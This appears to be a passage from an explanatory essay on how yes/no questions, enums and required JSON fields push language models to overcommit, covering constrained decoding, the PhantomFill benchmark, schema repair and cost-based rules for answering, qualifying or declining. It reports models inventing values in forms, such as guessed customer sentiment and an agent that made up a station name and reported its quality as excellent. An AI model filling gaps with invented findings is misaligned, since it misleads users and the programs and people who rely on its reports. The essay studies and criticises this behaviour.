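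That is a reasonable defence of broad claims. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under every wording of the multiple-choice prompt, even though rewording could move them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. The defence is weaker for claims about any single issue, and agreement among fixed-choice questionnaires can't show what a model would say if it could answer freely.

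### When several ratings are defensible

A list can also contain more than one right answer. Munot asked decision models which of ten passages helped show whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older. Two passages each gave one player's birth date, and the question required both. Munot asked for every supporting passage, but all three models gave the Rubin passage a probability above 0.90 and the Sharapova passage a probability below 0.10. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a strong preference for one correct option makes the others look wrong. Even when a list contained five identical copies of a correct option, the highest and lowest probabilities among the copies differed by 17 to 79 percentage points on average.

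Ratings can have the same problem. Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, such as whether a comment is toxic, and check the judge against human ratings. But a comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*.

Suppose ten people rate a comment. Four think that only "toxic" is reasonable, two think that only "not toxic" is, and four think that both are. If each person has to pick one rating, the share who pick "toxic" is

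0.4 + 0.4*f*

where *f* is the fraction of the four undecided raters who pick "toxic". The result can be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If a website removes comments that at least half of raters call toxic, the way these four people break a tie decides whether the comment stays up. A human panel and an AI judge could therefore interpret the comment in the same way but reach opposite verdicts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by standard forced-choice checks performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Guerdan and colleagues describe two ways to record when a rater considers more than one rating reasonable. Raters can select every rating they consider reasonable, or the list can include "maybe", with an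 instruction to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

AI judges also change their scores when they rate the same response again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each response and found that at least one score in five differed from the most common one. If a judge's score moves between 3 and 4, both scores may be defensible, or the judge may be erratic. Asking it to list every defensible score could help distinguish these cases, because a judge that answers "3 or 4" every time is consistent about which scores it considers reasonable.

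## Required fields in machine-readable output

Sometimes the reader of a model's answer is another program. Suppose the administrator runs one that checks a report on last night's backup each morning and deletes older copies if the backup finished. The program can't interpret a sentence such as "The log doesn't show", so the model has to fill in a form:

```
{
  "backup_status": "finished",
  "finish_time": "02:31"
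}
```

JSON is a text format that pairs each label with a value. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of an answer's fields and the values each may take. A *required* field must appear in every answer. An *enumerated* field, or *enum*, accepts only values from a closed list, such as "finished" and "failed". *Null* marks a field as empty, whereas zero and "false" are definite answers. A required field can still accept null, in which case the label must appear but the value can be empty.

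Required fields cause overcommitment when they accept neither null nor a value such as "unknown". Suppose a schema requires a job's status, which must be "finished" or "failed", and its finishing time. If the job's log has no completion entry, any output that fits the schema will make claims the log doesn't support.

Output that follows the schema can also have wrong values when the source contains the answer. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

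### How software blocks an honest answer

A developer can ask for a schema in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. The developer can instead enforce the schema with *constrained decoding*. Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, blocks the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities, as in the 2 + 2 example.

Suppose a model has to report the mood of the replies to a social media post, but can't see any replies. The schema allows "mixed", "positive" and "negative".

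| Answer | Probability before blocking | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | 0.90 | 0 |
| "mixed" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "positive" | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "negative" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The three permitted answers have a total probability of 0.10, so the software divides each answer's probability by 0.10. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this total the *feasible mass* and points out that constrained decoding distorts the model's probabilities most when the feasible mass is low.

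The output doesn't show the model's doubt. Another model might start with 0.54 for "mixed", 0.27 for "positive", 0.09 for "negative" and only 0.10 for declining. Dividing the first three by their sum, 0.90, also gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The two models would then produce the same distribution of answers, although the first would almost always decline if the format allowed it and the second rarely would.

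The blocking often starts before the model reaches the field. A model that would have begun "There are no replies" must instead write an opening brace and the field's label. By the time it chooses a value, the text looks like a form that someone is filling in normally.

Constrained decoding isn't harmful in itself. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and reasoning stay the same. If the correct answer has probability *P* without blocking, its probability with blocking is

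*P*/*Z*

where *Z* is the feasible mass at each step towards that answer, multiplied together. *Z* is never more than 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. In the example, the honest answer is to decline, which the schema rules out, so the proof doesn't apply. If the schema also permitted "insufficient_evidence" and the model gave that value 0.90, blocking would change nothing.

A model that would decline in its own words may assign little probability to the permitted wording. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small Qwen3 models requests and lists of ten software tools. In half of the tests, no tool was suitable and the right answer was "None". For the smallest model in English, restricting a one-line answer to the tool names and "None" lowered the rate of correctly declining from 59.0% to 35.5%. Some of the lost correct answers may have begun with other words, which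 the restriction would have blocked.

The same restriction raised that model's rate of correctly declining in Korean from 44.0% to 63.5%, but much of this kind of gain came from making answers readable. Across all the tests, the restriction corrected 698 failures to decline, and in 545 of them the model had previously given no readable answer. Compared with free writing, a restricted one-line answer significantly reduced the rate of correct declining in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and significantly increased it in none. However, it made the models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable.

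### The PhantomFill test

*PhantomFill*, which Usman released in July 2026, tests whether a form makes models invent answers. Its main inputs are 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. Any specific claim about what people said or felt is therefore unsupported.

Each model answered the same question about each post in three formats:

- **Prose:** two to four sentences, in which the model could say that it had no replies to read.
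- **Form with escape options:** every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **Form with required fields:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

As a control, another version of each post included three replies that agreed with each other. A specific answer was correct for that version, so a model that always declined to give one would have failed.

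Usman reports two main scores. The *coerced fabrication rate* is the share of responses to the required form that contain invented values. The *escape utilization rate* is 100% minus the fabrication rate on the form with escape options. A response that breaks the form without inventing anything lowers the first score and raises the second, so the second can overstate how often a model chose an escape option. Usman counts broken forms in a separate score.

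| Model | Invented answers, prose | Form with escape options | Form with required fields | Change from prose to required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% | +2 points |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% | No change |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | No change |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% | +35 points |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% | +18 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | No change |
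| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% | +5 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% | +8 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% | +12 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% | −55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% | −8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% | +13 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% | +98 points |

Usman's main claim is that the form itself causes hallucination. GPT-5.5's results are strong evidence for this, since the model never invented an answer when the form included options for not answering and always invented one when the form had no such options.

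The other models' results support the headline much less. Eight of the nine open models (the first nine in the table) already invented answers in 82% to 100% of prose trials. The nine averaged 91% in prose and 100% with required fields, and the largest rise was 35 points, for Gemma 4 e4B. Haiku and Sonnet invented fewer answers with required fields than in prose, and Haiku's rate fell to zero because it refused the form every time.

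Some of the smaller rises could also come from differences in scoring. A program checked the forms, but an AI judge scored the prose. A second judge agreed with it 93% of the time, so a change as small as 95% to 100% could reflect scoring errors.

The paper's summary also claims that all nine open models ignored the escape options, but the table contradicts this. Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing an answer in 40% of trials with that form and in only 12% of prose trials, so the escape options seem to have helped it.

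### When the software enforces the form

GPT-5.5's 100% came from a form that the prompt requested but no software enforced, so the model could have refused in prose, as Haiku did. Usman tested constrained decoding only on open models, and five of them produced usable results.

These five models invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape option and in every trial with escape options. In the 200 trials with escape options covered by the paper's table, the models never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they used one 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was. In one typical form, the model gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted an invented reply and then marked the controversy level as "insufficient_evidence".

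Usman concludes that the models notice the escape option but choose not to use it when that would mean giving no answer. The evidence is weak, because all 12 uses came from two of the five models, nine from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. All five models also invented answers in at least 82% of prose trials, so they may have failed to recognise that the replies were missing.

The instruction not to infer missing information made no difference to most models on the required form, but it led Phi-4 to enter null in every field, which reduced its rate of invented answers from 100% to 0%. That test had only ten trials per model.

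### Customers nobody heard

PhantomFill also includes 20 customer support tickets. Each lists details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it has a note that nobody transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 invented information in all 20 trials with required fields, but in none when it answered in prose or had escape options.

GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from the closed list every time. On one high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, it reported that the customer was "frustrated". This is a sensible guess, but it appears in the form as a finding. The model never invented a customer quote and wrote "no quote available" instead. It invented entries in the complaints list in three of 20 trials.

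Usman concludes that models invent content mostly in fields that leave no room for a disclaimer, and counts both enums and required lists among them. The results support this well for enums, but GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints for a required list in 17 of 20 trials, so a required list can leave room for an honest entry if its items are free text.

The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields (a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason). Usman calls this a *structured refusal*, a machine-readable output that indicates that a field can't be filled honestly and gives the reason. It doesn't match the schema, but a developer can write a program to recognise it and pass on the reason. When the tickets included transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three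 Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't due to general caution.

Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials in one test but never invented a customer's feelings in the other. The ticket form had a field for a verbatim quote, which may have made the missing evidence more obvious. Whatever the reason, a model's score on one kind of form doesn't reliably predict how it will handle another.

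PhantomFill has one author and uses synthetic inputs, all in English, from two subject areas. Usman ran the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Newer models may behave differently.

*CASCADE* (2026), a paper on software that predicts the effects of disturbing gene networks, provides some independent support. It describes a check for an empty enum field that never triggered, because the two models tested always supplied a value across six ambiguous requests. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a program that looks only for empty fields can miss this problem.

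### Advice from developers

OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs, a feature that makes responses match a schema, warns that the model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence when the input doesn't suit the task. This helps only if the schema allows those responses.

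The feature also requires developers to mark every field as required. They can make a field optional in practice by letting it accept null. In the guide's example, the type of a temperature unit can be text or null, but the list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". JSON Schema normally requires a value to meet both conditions, so null would be invalid. Developers who copy the example would need to add null to the list as well.

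Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature with limits that can discourage this repair. A request can include at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null, so a long form might have too many fields that accept null. The guide also recommends making fields required where possible to simplify a schema. Adding "unknown" to a closed list of text values avoids the 16-field limit, because the field still has only one type.

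Both companies already let a model break the schema to refuse an unsafe request, but developers have to add their own option for the model to report missing evidence. The choice of model also matters, though general descriptions of models may not predict their behavior. Anthropic's *define tools* warns that Haiku models may infer missing values, but in PhantomFill, Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form every time the evidence was missing.

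Some prompts instruct models to fill unknown fields with values that look real. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an Apple benchmark for turning images into forms, gives rules for required fields that a model can't read. Unless the schema sets a default, the model should enter the first value in a closed list, 0 for a number or "false" for a true/false field. If an image of the backup report were unreadable, these rules would produce "finished" because it comes before "failed" in the list. The same prompt also instructs the model never to hallucinate values.

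Those rules also shaped the benchmark's reference answers, so a model can score well by following them. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction from business documents, instead gives credit for null when a field is blank in the source and counts an invented value as an error.

Replacing a closed list with free text doesn't always prevent overcommitment, because the model can invent a value. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a factory's AI agent could enter any text as an equipment name. It searched for a station called "BOND-1", which didn't exist, found no records and reported that quality there was excellent. Across 72 searches and other tool calls, the model made up 43% of the names and similar identifiers. A closed list of real stations would have prevented the BOND-1 error, but it would still need an "unknown" option for requests that don't identify a station.

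### Other effects of asking for JSON

A request for JSON can change a model's answer even when no information is missing. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated the one-word survey that included "Name a tree", but asked for the word in JSON. "Serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of the answers to "Pick a word", and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all 31 prompts, the average unusualness score fell from 1.80 to 1.58, meaning a typical answer became about 1.2 times as common among the other models.

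Enforcing the schema added almost nothing to the effect of asking for JSON. Among the 36 models that supported enforcement, the average was 1.79 in ordinary chat, 1.56 with a request for JSON and 1.53 with enforcement. Asking for XML, another format that programs often use, had a similar effect, but asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied.

These prompts had many correct answers, so the results don't measure overcommitment. Parikh says that less variety does no harm when a field has one correct value. It could matter when the evidence is consistent with several values. For example, if a log could indicate either a disk fault or a power fault, a request for JSON might lead more models to make the same guess, but the survey didn't test such questions.

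Whether formats make models reason less accurately is a separate dispute. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could hurt reasoning but sometimes improved classification. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking open models for a format lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by about 1.6 more. Most of the recent commercial models they tested lost little or nothing. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute most of the loss to differences in prompts and formats. But even a form that doesn't impair reasoning may have no way to record that the log doesn't contain the answer.

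### Repairing a schema

The administrator's form needs only a few changes. Suppose it also asks why the server failed:

| Field | Faulty schema | Repaired schema | Honest value for this log |
|---|---|---|---|
| `evidence` | No such field | Short text | "Started 02:00; no completion entry. Disk or power fault possible." |
| `backup_status` | "finished" or "failed" | "finished", "failed", "not_run" or "unknown" | "unknown" |
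| `finish_time` | A time | A time or null | null |
| `failure_cause` | "disk" or "power" | "disk", "power", "both", "other" or "unknown" | "unknown" |

All four fields can stay required. The status "not_run" lets the model correct the assumption that a backup took place, which "unknown" would not do. It also explains why the finishing time is null, which could otherwise mean either that the backup failed or that the log is incomplete. The evidence field keeps the information that only two causes fit.

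The evidence field comes first because OpenAI's software produces fields in the order the schema lists them. The model therefore writes down what the log contains before it chooses a status. This may help it notice the gap, although it could still write a poor summary and base the status on it.

A long form may need a single option that lets the model decline the whole form while still following the schema. In the developer forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a user reported that GPT-5.2 had filled in an invoice form when given empty input, though the user couldn't reproduce this outside OpenAI's testing page. Another user suggested letting the model choose between the invoice fields and a short "insufficient_info" form. OpenAI doesn't allow this kind of choice at the outermost level of a schema, so it has to go inside a field.

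The program that reads the form has to change as well. If it deletes old backups unless the status is "failed", it will also delete them when the status is "unknown". It should delete them only when the status is "finished".

Since some models ignore escape options, the program should also check values against the source where it can. For example, it can reject a finishing time of "02:31" if that time doesn't appear in the log. The value "finished" is harder to check this way, because the model may have inferred it from several entries instead of copying it from one.

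## When to comply and when to change the format

Suppose two medicines are safe to take together unless the patient has a stomach ulcer. A patient asks a language model, "Can I take these two medicines together, yes or no?" The model doesn't know whether this patient has an ulcer, but four in five people who ask don't, so it gives a 0.8 chance that the combination is safe. It can reply in six ways, listed here from the closest to the request to the furthest from it:

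| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Comply | "Yes." |
| Comply and mark it as a best guess | "Yes, but that's a guess." |
| Comply and add one decisive condition | "Yes, unless you have a stomach ulcer." |
| Give the nearest honest format | "Safe for about four in five people." |
| Ask a question | "Do you have a stomach ulcer?" |
| Decline | "I can't say. Please ask a pharmacist." |

A bare "yes" overcommits. Calling it a guess makes the model's uncertainty clear, but the patient still doesn't know what could make the answer wrong. Adding the condition about ulcers makes the answer right for every patient who knows whether they have one. Adding a condition works only when one fact settles the question and the reader can check it. The administrator whose log lacks a completion entry has no such fact to check, so the model has to label its answer as a guess or report what the log contains.

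Medicine already has a less misleading format than yes or no for describing drug interactions. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the five categories of the drug reference LexiDrug: no known interaction, no action needed, monitor therapy, consider changing the therapy, and avoid the combination. But a finer scale also requires more knowledge. The three models in the study, all now old, did worse on pairs of drugs than models in earlier studies had. The researchers think this is probably because the earlier studies asked only whether two drugs interact, not how seriously. A model that can't tell "monitor" from "avoid" would still overcommit if it had to pick one of the five categories.

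Declining leaves out the most information, because the patient never learns that the combination is usually safe or that ulcers matter. Some systems surveyed by Wen and colleagues use a confidence threshold to turn every partly uncertain response into either a full answer or a full refusal, which rules out the four replies in between.

### Comparing the costs

One way to choose is to estimate what each reply costs on average:

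expected cost = probability of error × harm of the error + cost of departing from the format

Suppose a wrong "yes" costs 50, because the patient may bleed, and a wrong "no" costs 2, because the patient needlessly delays a dose. The conditional answer costs 1, for the extra reading and for not following the instruction exactly. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. The table also shows what happens if departing from the format costs 5, or if a wrong "yes" does very little harm:

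| Reply | Original costs | Departing costs 5 | A wrong "yes" costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 10 | **0.2** |
| "No" | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | **1.6** | 1.6 |
| "Yes, unless you have a stomach ulcer" | **1** | 5 | 1 |

The model's belief is 0.8 in all three columns, but the reply with the lowest expected loss (in bold) differs, so confidence alone can't determine whether a model should comply.

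These figures assume that patients know whether they have an ulcer. If 5% of those with an ulcer don't know about it, the expected loss from the conditional answer rises by 0.2 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5, to 1.5. If more than 6% don't know, "no" has the lower expected loss.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that "yes" is right, *a* the cost of a wrong "yes", *b* the cost of a wrong "no" and *d* the cost of departing from the format. If the conditional answer is never wrong, it is the cheapest reply when

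*d*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *d*/*a*

With the original penalties, this range runs from 0.5 to 0.98. The model should just say "yes" above it and "no" below it. The range shrinks as the penalty for departing, *d*, grows, and disappears once *d* exceeds about 1.9.

The idea of giving a non-answer its own penalty is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and relates the system's error rate to its rejection rate.

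*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for two possible answers. If either kind of error costs 1 and rejection costs *c*, the system should answer "yes" when *p* is above 1 − *c*, answer "no" when *p* is below *c*, and reject anything in between. With *c* = 0.2, it would reject the backup question at 0.55 and answer it at 0.99. (The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks follows the same logic.)

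*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a recent system for robots, shows that such a rule can work in practice. It lets a robot carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Before acting, the robot needs a probability above 2/3 that the instruction is clear if the only alternative is that the task is impossible, and above 18/19 if the only alternative is that it is unsafe.

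On household instructions, the average cost per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods, one of which told the model about the costs in its prompt. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new settings, its costs were significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons. Each decision also took eleven model outputs instead of one, which would be a lot of computation for an everyday yes/no question.

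### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the answer would reduce the expected loss by more than asking adds. In the medicine example, the better of the two permitted answers is "no", with an expected loss of 1.6. If the model knew whether the patient had an ulcer, it could always give the right answer and the loss would be zero, so asking is worth at most 1.6. If asking adds a loss of 1.5 because the patient has to reply and wait, it is better than answering "no" but worse than the conditional answer, which lets the patient supply the same fact without another exchange.

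The comparison would change if safety depended on ten facts about the patient, because a list of ten conditions takes longer to read than one or two well-chosen questions. People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how they would respond in situations such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" In some scenarios, the customer was as likely to want a cocktail as a soft drink, while in others the preference was almost certain. Uncertainty made people more inclined to list every drink when there were four, and more inclined to ask what the customer wanted when there were eight.

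A second experiment compared harmless mistakes, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, with harmful ones, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would be harmful, but whether they were uncertain at all made a bigger difference.

A model should also ask a clarifying question only if it can use the answer. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to abstain if it can't answer reliably under any plausible reading of the user's question. If the model doesn't know how the two medicines interact, asking about ulcers only delays having to say so.

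Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. The first is that the available information doesn't determine the answer, in which case the patient may be able to supply what is missing. The second is that the input is very different from anything in the training data, as it might be with a newly approved medicine. The patient probably can't help with that, so the model should decline and suggest someone who can.

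### A decision or a report

When the penalty for departing from the format is 5, the reply with the lowest expected penalty is "no", even though the model assigns an 80% probability to the combination being safe. That reply is sensible as advice but probably false as a statement about the medicines, and a patient who reads it as a statement of fact might stop a treatment they need.

"Can I take these together?" can ask for a decision ("Should I take both now?") or a report ("Is the combination safe?"). A decision depends on the evidence and the consequences of each choice, but a report should depend only on the evidence. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, draws a related distinction between *consistency*, whether a forecast matches the forecaster's judgment, and *value*, whether it helps people make better decisions. Here, "no" has value but lacks consistency.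 Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that leaving out uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency".

The person asking can often solve the problem by asking about the decision instead of the fact. If a backup log has no completion entry, the model can't honestly answer yes or no to "Did the backup finish?", but it can answer "no" to "Is it safe to assume that the backup finished?" The model can also address the decision itself if the format allows a few extra words. "Don't, until you've checked" is nearly as short as "no", and it gives the patient the same advice without claiming that the combination is dangerous.

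Philosophers of science have argued about a similar choice. Richard Rudner held that scientists must make value judgments, because the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should instead report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. In one example, tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but too weak for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. Both can use the probability that the batch is free of live virus, even though no single verdict would suit them both.

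Jeffrey admitted that this view has problems. Physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities, and Rudner objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. A version of Rudner's objection applies to a language model whenever its stated confidence is unreliable. People also have to act, and actions often don't come in degrees. Jeffrey's skater, who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as not, can't arrange to "fall in only part way". The patient with the two medicines has the same odds and the same problem, so a probability alone may not help much.

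The calculation for one patient also leaves out a harm of giving the safe answer every time. Too many irrelevant warnings probably make people less likely to notice the important ones. Clinicians dismiss up to 90% of hospital software's warnings about possible drug interactions, mainly because they consider them irrelevant, according to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*. In the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they dismissed 92% of 7,098 warnings.

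A model that answered "no" to every patient in the example would be wrong four times out of five. If the resulting loss of trust raised the penalty for a wrong "no" from 2 to more than 6.25, the conditional answer would have a lower expected penalty than "no", even with a penalty of 5 for departing from the format.

### Conditions for and against complying

In practice, nobody will put numbers on most requests, but a few features of the situation show which way the costs lean.

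A model should usually comply when the person asking knows the answer is a guess, because they can discount or check it, so an error does less harm. A game-show contestant who guesses when the Seven Years' War began doesn't mislead anyone. This can hold even when the stakes are high. If a doctor says, "I know the scan is unclear, but which of these two diagnoses is likelier?", naming one diagnosis is honest and useful.

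Complying also makes sense when the stakes are low, either because the request is minor, such as naming a tree or picking a film, or because a mistake would be easy to undo. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent told to clean up a user's downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash is a reasonable guess at what the user wants, but deleting it permanently is riskier. Ten models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to go ahead when an action was irreversible. Some of the test cases also changed other details, so reversibility may not explain the whole difference.

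If the format has a suitable escape option, such as "unknown" in a list, the model can comply without overcommitting. Choosing that option has almost no downside, so there is rarely a reason to write a paragraph instead.

A false presupposition is the clearest reason to change the format. When "yes" and "no" would both mislead, choosing the more likely one doesn't help, so the model should correct the question unless a mistake would hardly matter.

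High stakes are a reason to change the format when the model is uncertain, but not when the evidence is strong. If the log shows that the backup finished at 2:31, a caveat about the small chance of faulty software would only distract the administrator.

The model should also be more willing to change the format when the reader won't see the instruction, as when a company's hidden instructions limit a customer-service model to one-word answers. A customer who doesn't know about the limit is less likely to check a bare "Yes". The company may have good reasons for wanting short answers, but it bears little of the harm if the customer relies on a wrong one. Adding a condition of a few words to the answer would often serve both.

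### When a program reads the answer

A person who asked for one word can still read "Yes, unless you have a stomach ulcer", but a program that expects "yes" or "no" may not be able to use that answer at all. There may also be nobody to reply if the model asks a question. When a program receives the answer, the harm from departing from the format depends on what the program does with output it can't read.

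The backup program deletes old backups if the latest one finished. If it receives a sentence instead of a form, it might stop and alert the administrator, causing a delay of a few minutes. It might crash overnight unnoticed, so the next backup never runs. Or it might treat anything other than "failed" as a success and delete the old copies, which is as bad as the model wrongly answering "finished". The model usually can't predict which of these will happen.

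The safest choice is an escape value that the schema already allows. If there isn't one, a structured refusal works when the developer has written the program to recognise it. Failing that, the model should break the format openly if a wrong value would do more harm than a stopped program. The developer can judge this much better in advance than the model can at the time.

Free text is also hard to interpret, even for programs that accept it. Pochampally asked models whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. When the models answered in their own words, 130 of 1,440 replies (about 9%) could not be matched to any of these decisions.

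A program that can sort every free-text answer into a category may still lose the conditions attached to an answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 60 medical cases and asked how urgently the patient needed care. About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Two AI judges then converted each answer to one of four levels of urgency.

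One patient had symptoms of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. The judges often recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

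Across all 60 cases, forced letters matched the accepted level of urgency 84.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for free text. Forced choice may have done better partly because a model that can't state a condition chooses the safer action, but the study can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. Free text did better in the researchers' earlier experiment on an asthma case, where three of five models chose the right letter at most 24% of the time but always recommended emergency care in free text. A developer who needs a category should therefore test both formats on the actual task, and keep the free text if a person might need the condition it states.

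### Where the rule fails

The first problem is that the model often doesn't know how serious each kind of error would be. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that this is usually the case in practice. A model reading the backup log may not know that the administrator is about to wipe a disk. Developers' published guidance can supply sensible defaults, but it can't anticipate every use.

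Rough estimates are often enough, though. At a probability of 0.8, the conditional answer about the medicines has the lowest expected loss as long as a wrong "yes" is more than 5 times as bad as a slightly longer answer and a wrong "no" is more than 1.25 times as bad. Someone who can't say whether internal bleeding is 20 or 200 times as bad as a slightly longer answer can still be sure that it is more than 5 times as bad.

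The rule also needs a reasonably accurate probability, though not an exact one. In the medicine example, the conditional answer is best for any probability from 0.5 to 0.98, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.7 or 0.9. Errors matter when they move the probability across a threshold. Suppose the model gives a 0.99 chance that the combination is safe, but is right only 90% of the time when it is this confident. It will calculate an expected loss of 0.5 for "yes" and give a flat answer, but the actual average loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. An overconfident model will therefore comply in some of the cases where a qualification is most valuable.

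*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different kinds of answer. If a model's "yes" answers about the medicines tend to be overconfident, this could mean requiring more confidence for "yes" than the consequences of errors and rejections alone would suggest.

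Asking a model the same question several times doesn't necessarily give a usable probability. Derner tested a version of the robot system that relied only on a vote among ten sampled answers. The votes were often unanimous, so easy and difficult instructions got the same confidence score. With two of the six model set-ups, that score was too low to justify acting, so the robot never carried out a clear instruction. Adding separate ratings for ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved this.

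The third problem is that one answer may have several readers with different costs. Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* gives the example of a weather forecast. Each user can pay for protection against bad weather or risk a loss, and should pay when the probability of bad weather is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss. A forecaster who says only "bad weather" or "no bad weather" has to choose one threshold for everybody, which Wilks describes as "usurping the role of the decision makers".

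Wilks's example includes a set of perfectly calibrated forecasts, which make it possible to work out what this costs a particular user. Suppose a farmer can pay $100 to protect a crop from a $1,000 loss, and the forecaster announces bad weather whenever its probability is at least 50%. The forecaster does this on 30% of days, and on another 8.8% of days bad weather arrives unannounced. If the farmer follows the forecasts, the average daily cost is

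0.30 × $100 + 0.088 × $1,000 = $118

Protecting the crop every day would cost only $100, so the farmer would do better to ignore the forecasts. If the forecasts gave probabilities, the farmer could protect the crop only when the chance of bad weather was above 10%, and the average cost would fall to $71. But for a farmer whose protection costs $500, the 50% threshold is exactly right. A language model that gives thousands of readers a flat "yes" likewise chooses one threshold for all of them.

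## Developers' rules and the objections to them

A model often can't tell how much harm a wrong answer would do, so developers set some defaults in advance. One of Anthropic's defaults, published in its *Claude Opus 4.7 system prompts*, lets Claude "decline the short form, give a nuanced answer, and explain why" when someone asks for a yes/no or one-word answer about a complex or contested issue or figure.

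A *system prompt* is text that a model receives before the user's first message in every conversation. Anthropic added the rule to Claude's system prompt in April 2026. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes the rule as a guard against a popular trick, in which people force a model to answer yes or no to a controversial question and take a screenshot. Someone who later sees only the "Yes" may not know that the model was limited to two answers.

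### Where Anthropic's rule applies

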